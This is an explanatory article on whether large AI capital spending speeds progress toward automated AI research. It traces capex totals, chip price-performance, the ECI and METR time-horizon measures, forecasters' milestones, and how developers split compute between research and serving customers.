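# Large-scale AI investment and the pace of AI capability gains

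## The argument and the quantities it compares

Large-scale AI investment is the money that technology companies put into the data centres, computer chips and power equipment that artificial intelligence runs on, now hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Most of it counts as capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on assets that a company expects to use for years. Many people see this spending as a sign that AI will soon do AI research with little or no human labour, which forecasters call automated research. Sceptics reply that large spending on AI infrastructure does not by itself guarantee rapid progress toward automated research.

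AI spending has grown a good deal during the debate about it. "Tens of billions of dollars" once described the whole industry's outlay. The outlet Arpu gives Microsoft's capex forecast as $175 billion, and if that covers one year, Microsoft alone spends tens of billions every few months. The argument has to hold at today's level of spending, because a sceptic could have been right at the old scale and wrong at the new one, now that a single firm can afford training projects that nobody could before.

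### What the money pays for

Compute is the amount of calculation available or used. Engineers measure it in operations (single additions or multiplications) or as the equivalent number of a standard chip, usually Nvidia's H100.

An AI model is a very large network of adjustable numbers. To train it, a developer feeds it data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce its errors. The first and longest stage, pretraining, teaches the model to predict text. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards answers that succeed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model for customers is called inference, and every answer uses additional compute. Companies also use compute to test research ideas, often on small models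 that they never release. Research compute means the compute used for training and these experiments, excluding what is used to serve customers.

Developers can get a better model by using more compute or better methods. Improvement in methods is called algorithmic progress, and it means that the same compute yields a more capable model than before. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting unseen data after pretraining. Yet o3 scored 149 on a capability scale where GPT-4o scored 127, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning takes compute too, but a measure of pretraining alone would have missed the gain.

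Researchers often fold the two sources of improvement into one quantity:

effective compute = training compute × gain from better algorithms since a reference date

If a company trains with ten times the compute and its methods are three times as efficient, its effective compute has risen thirtyfold. The two factors are not quite independent, although the formula treats them as if they were. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson's hypothetical example is a network design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A company that could afford only the smaller run would hardly notice the gain, so some algorithmic progress is open only to companies that can already pay for large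 runs.

### The sceptical argument, step by step

Spelled out, the sceptic's case is a chain of five premises.

1. Money buys compute at a changing price. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard by a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. The gains came in spurts: almost none until mid-2024, then roughly a doubling. The same capex can therefore mean quite different amounts of calculation.
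2. Only part of that compute reaches research. Some of it serves customers, and some belongs to companies that do not train leading models at all. A best guess from Epoch AI is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide.
3. Capability rises much more slowly than compute. A further step up takes a multiple of the compute behind the last one, where a fixed extra amount would not do.
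4. Progress also needs better algorithms, and someone has to think of them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the dependence as mutual: a researcher with no compute has no way to test an idea, and chips are of little use until somebody thinks of an experiment to run on them.
5. Automated research lies at an unknown distance. Even a company that knew exactly how much capability its money would buy could not say whether that was enough.

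Losses at each step between investment and capability gains multiply. If a company doubles its compute but halves the share that goes to research in order to keep up with demand, its research compute stays the same. A sceptic can rebut the claim that investment guarantees capability gains by showing that any one step can fail.

This also makes the claim easy to defend, perhaps too easy. Hardly anything in technology is guaranteed, and a person can accept all five premises and still think the spending makes automated research likely within a few years. Bengio and colleagues see substantial uncertainty about how investment will turn into capability, and their scenarios to 2030 range from stagnation to acceleration. Estimating how much a given rise in spending speeds up capability gains is harder, and requires numbers for each link between the two.

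Algorithmic progress also depends partly on money, because people need compute to test their ideas and companies buy that compute. A larger budget pays for more experiments as well as larger models.

### The case for reading progress from spending

The opposing case starts from the fact that spending has grown exponentially for years and capability has risen with it. Epoch AI itself describes scale as the dominant factor in AI progress. Developers have multiplied the compute behind leading language models by about five every year since 2020, roughly ten-thousand-fold in all. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 49% annual gain in performance per dollar gives 3.5 × 1.49, or about 5.2, which is close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI observes. The periods do not match exactly, but the calculation suggests that bigger budgets account for most of the growth in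 training compute and cheaper chips for the rest.

This view requires only that a relation that has held across a factor of ten thousand continues to hold for roughly another factor of ten, not that it is guaranteed to. The premises about price, research share and algorithms were equally true in 2021, and AI still progressed after that.

Money could also matter through what forecasters call a software feedback loop, the route that worries them most. If AI improves the algorithms used to make AI, progress can speed up without more chips. Spending would then only need to get AI to the point where the loop becomes strong. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take a recent estimate of faster progress at Anthropic as evidence that AI is already speeding up research there.

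An older form of the dispute was about whose compute matters. OpenAI had published data showing very fast growth in the compute used by the largest AI projects. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* points out that these data describe only the best-funded projects. They are plainly relevant if progress depends on what the single richest team can do at a given time, but they imply rather little if it depends on how much compute talented researchers can typically get. Both sides could accept the data and still disagree about what to expect next, and the same is true of capex today.

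### A large budget is not a growing one

Much confusion in this debate comes from mixing up a level with a growth rate. Suppose a company spends the same large sum on chips every year, the first year's spending buys 10 units of compute, and no chip wears out. The table shows the company's total stock of compute, first with performance per dollar constant and then with it improving by 49% a year, the rate in Epoch AI's dashboard.

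| Year | Total compute, constant prices | Growth on the year before | Total compute, falling prices | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – | 10 | – |
| 2 | 20 | 100% | 24.9 | 149% |
| 3 | 30 | 50% | 47.1 | 89% |
| 4 | 40 | 33% | 80.2 | 70% |
| 5 | 50 | 25% | 129.5 | 61% |

The company spends the same large budget every year. If chip prices stay constant, it adds 10 units each year, and the growth rate of its total falls toward zero. If chips get cheaper, so that each year's budget buys 49% more than the last, the growth rate still falls, but only toward 49%.

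This matters because of the premise that each gain in capability requires multiplying compute. If each gain takes, say, five times the compute of the last, a company on a flat budget will wait longer and longer for the next one, however large that budget is. The post *Slowdown After 2028* applies the same reasoning to the industry. It estimates that the compute of the largest training systems grows 3.55-fold a year while funding rises, and would grow only 1.4-fold a year once funding levels off. The change in spending from the previous year is therefore more informative than a record total.

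### Two measures of capability

Any claim about how quickly capability rises with compute requires a measure of capability, but capability has no natural unit. Most of the debate uses one of two measures.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) starts from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. A single benchmark has a short useful life: early models score near zero, later ones near 100%, and at either end it cannot tell a good model from a better one. Epoch AI got round this by stitching nearly 40 benchmarks together. In the statistical model behind the index, each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores climb as capability grows. The expected score is then

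1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so that a model whose capability just equals the benchmark's difficulty scores one half. Epoch AI fit all these numbers at once, from every score they have. Two AI models can then sit on the same scale even if they never took the same test.

Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Non-reasoning models have improved by 6 points a year.

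The index's main weakness is that it is built from benchmark scores. Developers can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks, and the index will then overstate what the model can do elsewhere. A single number also doesn't show how a model's ability varies across tasks, which is a problem when the question is whether AI can do a particular job, in this case research.

The other measure, the time horizon, has a more intuitive unit. The evaluation organisation METR has skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system, several times each, and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This length is the time a person needs, and the AI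 usually finishes much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against the most common misreading, which is to take a two-hour horizon to mean that the AI works alone for two hours. The AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

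Horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. In a January note, one of the measure's main authors at METR (2026) cited an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The trend is more certain. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Even so, equal multiples of the horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, human time hardly predicts difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30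 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

A more serious problem is that METR's tasks are cleaner than real work. They are self-contained, well specified and can mostly be graded automatically, and developers can most easily train models on tasks of this kind. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with data on actual work inside two companies. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from ECI scores, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but only an enormous conversion error could explain the whole gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, which would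 put the 50% horizon on that work at a few hours at most.

METR has been moving its tests toward such work. Its older task suite gave unreliable readings above 16 hours. The full title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, AI models had to design new evaluations for METR, but the staff found none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

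The premise that capability rises slowly means different things depending on which of the two measures is used. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, so the horizon grows about sevenfold each year, faster than the fivefold growth in training compute. Economists would ask for the elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by one per cent, but a percentage change in the ECI is meaningless because the index has no true zero. The safest version of the premise is that equal gains on the ECI have required multiplying compute, even with help from better algorithms. This version leaves open whether those gains are small or large for the purpose of automating research.

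### What would count as automated research

Forecasters have tried to define the goal with milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the arrival of an Automated Coder as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This bar is higher because research also requires judging which ideas deserve an experiment and what a disappointing result means. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, a later milestone, at least equals top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

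Researcher uplift falls well short of these. It is the factor by which AI tools speed up human researchers' work, and it is larger than the resulting speed-up in overall progress because experiments still have to run and compute still limits them. Lifland and colleagues stress that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

Companies also set their own milestones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that the company reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The qualification "under human direction" is important because OpenAI's agents still often fail at tasks of a few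 hours without help. People at the company still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

Some forecasters have quickly changed their minds about how far off the larger milestones are. Early in 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. By November both expected the harder milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027. New evidence drove these changes, but the forecasts also rest on assumptions that nobody can yet check. The January note from METR highlights one, the rate at which successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder. Changing that parameter alone can move the forecast date for the first Automated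 Coder from 2028 to 2050.

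## How much is spent and how much computing it buys

Companies report their spending on data centres and chips every quarter, so the figures linking money to compute are more reliable than those for any later step in the argument. The best-known totals for 2026 still differ by more than $200 billion because they cover different companies and use different accounting rules.

### The spending record

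The longest series comes from *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart by the American asset manager Vanguard. Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest cloud data centres.

| Year | Capex ($ billion) | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 97 | – |
| 2021 | 131 | +35% |
| 2022 | 159 | +21% |
| 2023 | 154 | −3% |
| 2024 | 241 | +56% |
| 2025 | 416 | +73% |
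| 2026 (part estimate) | 777 | +87% |

Spending has risen eightfold in six years, and growth has accelerated every year since 2023. The consensus forecast is that spending will reach about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and stay near that level to 2030, which would greatly affect timelines for AI progress.

Headlines about AI spending usually refer to Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. In spring 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* that the four companies together spent $410 billion on capex in 2025 and planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, a rise of 77%. The total has hardly changed since then, although the companies' shares of it have. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) compiled the figures from their third-quarter results.

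| Company | Capex, July–September 2026 | Change on a year earlier | Guidance for 2026, in January | Guidance for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | +118% | $200bn | $220bn |
| Google | $51.4bn | +114% | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | +80% | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | about +30% | over $140bn (estimate) | $170bn |
| All four | $210bn | +84% | over $640bn | $720–740bn |

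(Microsoft's growth rate is calculated from the total and the figures for the other three companies.) The four companies spent over $515 billion in the first nine months of the year, which leaves $205–225 billion for the last quarter, about as much as they spent in the record third quarter. Amazon told investors to expect "meaningfully more" spending in 2027, and Google told them to expect a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend a combined trillion dollars that year.

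The market researcher TrendForce tracks capital spending by nine companies, including Oracle and the Chinese firms ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. In October it forecast that they would spend $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). It expects their spending to grow another 60% in 2027, to more than $1.5 trillion.

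TrendForce has repeatedly raised these forecasts. A year earlier, its *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) covered eight companies, the same group without ByteDance. By February, *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026* (2026) had raised the figure for those eight by more than a third. In May, TrendForce (2026) added ByteDance and forecast about $830 billion. Its forecast for 2027 was still only $1.3 trillion in August. Adding ByteDance cannot account for the rise in the 2026 forecast from $520 billion to $957 billion. The rise reflects both higher prices and bigger plans, and only the bigger plans mean more compute.

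### Why the totals disagree

The figures for four and for nine companies don't fit together well. If the nine spend $957 billion in 2026 and the four about $730 billion, the other five spend about $227 billion. A rise of 106% to $957 billion implies that the nine spent about $465 billion in 2025, and subtracting the four's spending that year leaves only $55 billion for the other five. Oracle and the four Chinese companies would therefore have to quadruple their spending in a year. Yet in August TrendForce expected the Chinese companies' spending to grow by somewhat more than 80%, and Oracle alone is unlikely to make up the difference.

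A more likely explanation is that TrendForce's figures mix accounting definitions, and Microsoft's results show how much the definition can matter. Microsoft's total capex for the September quarter was $45.2 billion, which includes items such as finance leases (long-term rentals that accountants treat as purchases). Its cash capex, the money it paid for property and equipment, was $39.4 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), a Chinese report on the results. Cash capex more than doubled from a year earlier, while total capex rose by only about 30%.

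TrendForce's May release seems to compare total capex for 2026 with cash capex for 2025. It forecast that Microsoft's capex would grow by about 130% to $190 billion, which implies about $83 billion in 2025, or $21 billion a quarter. That is close to Microsoft's cash capex for the September quarter of 2025, but total capex that quarter was around $35 billion. Comparing the two measures overstates growth. If the October forecast does the same, part of its 106% growth comes from this mismatch. The four companies' own figures, which give growth of 76–80%, are a better guide.

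Capex figures also depend on what each company counts. Meta (2026) includes principal payments on finance leases in its guidance. Amazon's capex covers its whole business, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion in the third quarter. Some future compute hardly appears in capex. Meta is paying 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent them from 2028 and 2029.

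Adding the AI developers' own commitments to these totals would count the same chips twice. Anthropic, for example, has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's compute by May 2033 (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*), and much of that money will pay for equipment that Microsoft records as its own capex. The totals therefore attribute spending to the company that owns the chips, which may not be the one that trains models on them.

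### What a dollar of capex pays for

A company that wants to run AI chips first buys land and puts up a building. The building needs a grid connection or its own generators, as well as transformers, backup power and cooling. The company then installs racks of AI servers, which do most of their arithmetic on specialised processors such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Memory holds the data the processors are working on, and networking equipment links thousands of servers so that they can train a single model.

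Compute is measured in operations, and only the processors carry these out. Processors are useless without other equipment, such as memory and power lines, but a company that pays more for that equipment gets no extra operations.

Alphabet, Google's parent, reported spending about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure on servers and networking equipment and about 35% on the data centres themselves. Microsoft put about three-quarters of its capex into short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and ordinary processors along with their increasingly expensive memory and storage, according to 陆 (2026), *微软最新财报出炉*, a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai. The two companies categorise their spending differently, so the shares are only roughly comparable.

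Alphabet writes off its servers over six years and its data centres over seven to 40 years. A building can therefore house several generations of chips, and spending on sites now will lower the cost of adding compute later.

A cruder estimate for the whole group uses TrendForce's forecast that worldwide AI server revenue will be about $479 billion in 2026, half of the nine companies' capex. Many other firms and governments also buy AI servers, so the nine must spend less than half of their capex on them. Processors are only one part of each server, so by this estimate well under half of their capex goes on AI processors.

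### From dollars to compute

The amount of compute that a company buys is the number of dollars it spends on chips multiplied by the performance each dollar buys. Growth rates multiply in the same way:

growth in compute bought = growth in chip spending × growth in performance per dollar

Each growth figure here is a multiple, so 2.5 means that the quantity becomes two and a half times as large. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Dividing that by the 1.49-fold annual gain in performance per dollar gives the growth in chip spending:

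2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.7

or about 70% a year. The percentages cannot simply be added, since 70% more money spent on chips that are 49% better value gives about 150% more compute.

The result is an average, and single years can be very different because performance per dollar improves in spurts, most recently when buyers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Buying 2.5 times the compute costs 2.5 times as much in a year with no improvement, but only 1.25 times as much in a year when performance per dollar doubles. A forecast that applies the 49% average to a single year could therefore be far too high or too low. Epoch AI also works in constant 2025 dollars, while companies report capex in current dollars. With inflation at 3%, spending growth of 68% would appear in company accounts as about 73%.

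Compute did not closely follow capex in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of compute added each quarter grew at a rate of roughly sixfold a year in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for Nvidia's H100. Performance per dollar was nearly flat, so spending on AI chips must have grown about sixfold too, but hyperscaler capex fell by 3%. The hyperscalers evidently moved money from other equipment to AI chips, and other buyers bought more of them too.

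Total capex was therefore a poor guide to compute in 2023. Compute grew far faster than the budgets, which counts against the sceptics. However, a company that raises the share of its capex spent on AI chips from 10% to 60% can buy six times as many on a flat budget only once, because the share cannot exceed 100%. As AI comes to dominate these budgets, compute growth will depend increasingly on budget growth.

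### Comparing the growth of capex and chip spending

Epoch AI's trend is for companies to buy 2.5 times as much compute each year. If performance per dollar is still rising by 49% a year, that implies chip spending is growing by about 70% a year. If capex has doubled in 2026, companies might instead buy about three times as much compute as in 2025.

Much of this gap disappears when the comparison is like for like. The four largest American companies report growth of 76–80%, while the 106% figure is TrendForce's estimate for a wider group and may include an accounting effect. The periods also differ, since Epoch AI's rates are averages over several years and 2026 has been an exceptional year. Vanguard's total rose from $154 billion in 2023 to $777 billion in 2026, an average of 72% a year. That is close to the implied growth in chip spending, though partly by luck, because Epoch AI counts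 chips sold to everyone and Vanguard counts everything that a few companies bought.

Chip spending and capex seem to have grown at about the same pace over several years. The jump in spending in 2026 may bring a smaller jump in compute, for three reasons.

Companies pay for buildings before they fill them with chips. Suppose a firm spends $35 on sites for every $65 of chips they will hold, and builds each site a year before the chips arrive. If it plans to double its chip purchases next year, from $65 to $130, it has to spend $70 on sites now. Its capex this year rises from $100 to $135, but it buys the same number of chips. So when spending accelerates, capex rises before compute does.

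Some suppliers also ask companies to pay in advance to secure supply, and TrendForce gave these payments as one reason for raising the 2027 forecast. The payments add no computing power until the chips arrive. Alphabet's agreements extend further into the future. At the end of September it had $924 billion in commitments to future purchases, more than four times its capex for the whole year. Such commitments make later cuts harder, though the money hasn't yet been spent.

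### Rising component prices

The third reason is that companies are paying more for the same parts. In the spring, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed $25 billion of what was then a $190 billion budget to higher prices for memory chips and other components. The same equipment would have cost $165 billion at the old prices, so the increases added about 15%. If the other three companies faced the same increase, the four companies' combined $725 billion would have bought what $630 billion bought at the old prices, and growth of 77% would shrink to about 54%. The other three may have faced larger or smaller increases than Microsoft, but Meta also cited component prices, especially for memory, when it raised its forecast by $10 billion in the spring, along with competition for land, power and skilled workers.

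Spending on servers is also growing faster than the number sold. The research firm IDC found that revenue from all servers rose by 52% in the second quarter of 2026, while the number sold rose by 15.4%, so the average server cost about 32% more than a year earlier. TrendForce expects AI server revenue to rise by more than 90% in 2027, to nearly $920 billion, and shipments to rise by almost 36%, which would increase revenue per server by about 41%. ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026) quotes Baron Fung of the research firm Dell'Oro Group, who in June expected memory and storage prices to remain a major cause of capex growth this year.

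Part of the 41% increase in average price pays for extra compute, because newer systems are more powerful and many buyers are moving to rack-scale systems, which the manufacturer sells as a complete cabinet of linked servers. By contrast, the server maker Dell, whose AI server revenue doubled in a year, attributed the growth mainly to selling more servers, with higher prices contributing less.

Price rises can enter the spending identity in different places. An AI processor comes with some memory built in, so more expensive memory raises the processor's price and lowers measured performance per dollar. More expensive memory elsewhere in the server raises capex but does not change the processor's price. A company can therefore get less compute for its capex even while Epoch AI's figure for chip performance per dollar keeps improving.

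The identity gives rough bounds for 2027, assuming that spending on AI chips grows about 1.92-fold, the rate TrendForce expects for AI server revenue. If performance per dollar improves at its recent average, companies will buy 1.92 × 1.49, or about 2.9, times as much new compute as in 2026. If component prices cancel the whole improvement, they will buy 1.9 times as much. Epoch AI's current figure of 2.5 lies between the two. Even the lower figure would be very fast growth by the standards of most industries, so with inflation on this scale, higher spending would still buy much more compute, though less than it would have otherwise.

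### From purchase to operation

AI chips need power, cooling and a network before they can be used for research. Epoch AI estimates that a company can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in 2.1 years, so one begun in December 2026 would open around the start of 2029. A data centre of that size draws about as much electricity as a million American homes. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should reach the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, and Meta had to commit to a project of that size well before anyone knew what AI would be able to do by then.

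Companies try to time chip deliveries for the end of construction, so the chips do not normally wait two years. If the building or its power supply is late, the company owns chips that it cannot switch on. Six months of idleness uses up a twelfth of a server's six-year accounting life. With performance per dollar improving at 49% a year, the same money spent six months later would also have bought about 22% more performance. But a company that waits might pay more for memory or lose its place in the queue, which helps explain why firms pay early even when they are unsure of their building schedules.

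Microsoft is the clearest recent example of delay. It forecast capex of more than $50 billion for the September quarter but spent $45.2 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Hood attributed the shortfall to other companies delivering capacity late, and Microsoft cut its forecast for the year from $175 billion to about $170 billion. The delay is small, around 3% of the year's budget, and Microsoft still opened 24 data centres in the quarter and expects to spend more than $50 billion in the next one. But it has been short of capacity all year. In the spring Hood expected the shortage to last through at least the end of 2026 while the company worked to bring processors and storage online faster, and in October Herrera quoted her as saying that demand still exceeded supply.

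Buyers also wait for AI servers they have ordered from Dell. In the quarter to the end of July, Dell took $60.9 billion of orders for AI servers, recognised $16.4 billion of revenue from AI servers, and ended with a backlog of $95 billion. At that rate of revenue, clearing the backlog would take almost a year and a half. Some customers may have asked for later delivery because their buildings were not ready, so a shortage of parts may not explain the whole backlog.

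Delays of this sort matter because so much of the world's AI compute is new. The chips sold in a given quarter add to the installed stock, meaning all the chips companies already own. If additions grow steadily by a factor of 2.5 a year, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, and chips from the past twelve months make up 60% of it. Retiring old chips hardly affects the total while growth continues at this pace, since companies would have bought less than 1% as much compute six years earlier as they buy today.

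Under the same assumption, if chips take d years to go from purchase to operation, the share of purchased compute that is running is

1 / 2.5^d

If the total compute purchased grows 2.5-fold a year and takes three months to start running, about 80% of it is in operation at any time. The share falls to 63% with a six-month wait and to 40% with a one-year wait. The wait slows growth only when it gets longer, because with a constant wait the compute in operation follows the same curve as purchases with a delay. If the wait stretched from three months to six over a year, the compute in operation would double that year instead of growing 2.5-fold, even if every company spent what it planned.

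## How much of the computing reaches research

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware their models run on. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic's capex was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, while it spent about $9 billion on computing, most of it rented. Working out how much of the industry's capex ends up in research therefore requires tracing the chips from owner to user and finding out what each user does with them.

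### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned the hardware.

| Developer | Million H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
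| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents then running worldwide. That world total assumes chips start running three months after their sale. If they take six months, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers had half.

Much of the rest belongs to the same parent companies. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but around half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. DeepMind shares the other half with services such as recommendation systems. Meta also uses its chips to select the posts and advertisements people see on Instagram, and in mid-2025 outside analysts thought this took about as much compute as its frontier AI work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) lists other likely users: smaller developers, firms that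 run freely downloadable models for customers, and groups building models for images, biology or robotics.

Chips can also change users after they are bought. SpaceXAI used its Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, for its own work until it agreed this year to rent the whole site to Anthropic. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic signed deals with SpaceX between May and October for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029.

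### Experiments and final training runs

Compute that does not serve customers goes to experiments and to final training runs, which produce the models a developer releases. Experiments here include trial runs at several sizes and generating artificial training data.

The best-known estimate of this division is for OpenAI in 2024. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments*, Epoch AI began with press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors that September. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving customers, and $1 billion for research compute amortised over "multiple years", so the 2024 accounts included only part of the research cost. Epoch AI assumed a two-year amortisation period and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research, so Epoch AI combined the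 two into $5 billion of research and development (R&D) compute.

It then estimated what the final runs had cost. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly rent of a chip. The ranges were 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 an hour. Taking the (geometric) middle of each gives

63,000 chips × 2,900 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

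Including the other models released around that time, the total was roughly $500 million. Final runs therefore accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending and 7% of its compute spending overall.

The investor documents included a projection for the last quarter of 2024, and the two-year amortisation schedule is a guess. The guess matters little, because a three-year schedule would lower the final runs' share of R&D to 8% and ignoring amortisation would raise it to 12%. A more serious ambiguity is how to classify the trial runs that prepare for a final run. Epoch AI counted them as experiments, but including them in the cost of training GPT-4.5 would raise the share.

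Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for two smaller Chinese developers that had published accounts to sell shares. Final runts took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. One uncertain estimate, for a video model, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's training total, and without it MiniMax's share would also be around 12%. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax may fit that expectation but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to show whether it is right.

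All these shares refer to money. Denain and Wu converted the operations in a training run into dollars with the formula

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

where peak speed is in operations per second and utilisation is the fraction of that speed which a job actually achieves. A run of 10^25 operations at 25% utilisation, on chips with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second, takes 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million at $2 an hour. At half the utilisation it costs twice as much. Experiments tend to have low utilisation because jobs fail and chips wait between runs, so they probably account for a smaller share of the operations than of the bill.

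### The growing cost of serving customers

More recent figures show how companies divide compute between R&D and customers, but not how much goes to final training runs. The 2025 figures for Anthropic and the two Chinese companies come from Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending. OpenAI's come from reports that it spent $16 billion on compute in 2025, split about evenly between R&D and customers.

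| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving customers | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0bn | $1.8bn | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8bn | about $8bn | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142m | $38m | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183m | $9m | 95% |

Anthropic's numbers come from press reports of the company's own "optimistic" projections, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative. They still fit the expected pattern, in which a company with few customers spends nearly everything on R&D, then uses a larger share of its chips to serve customers as its products gain users.

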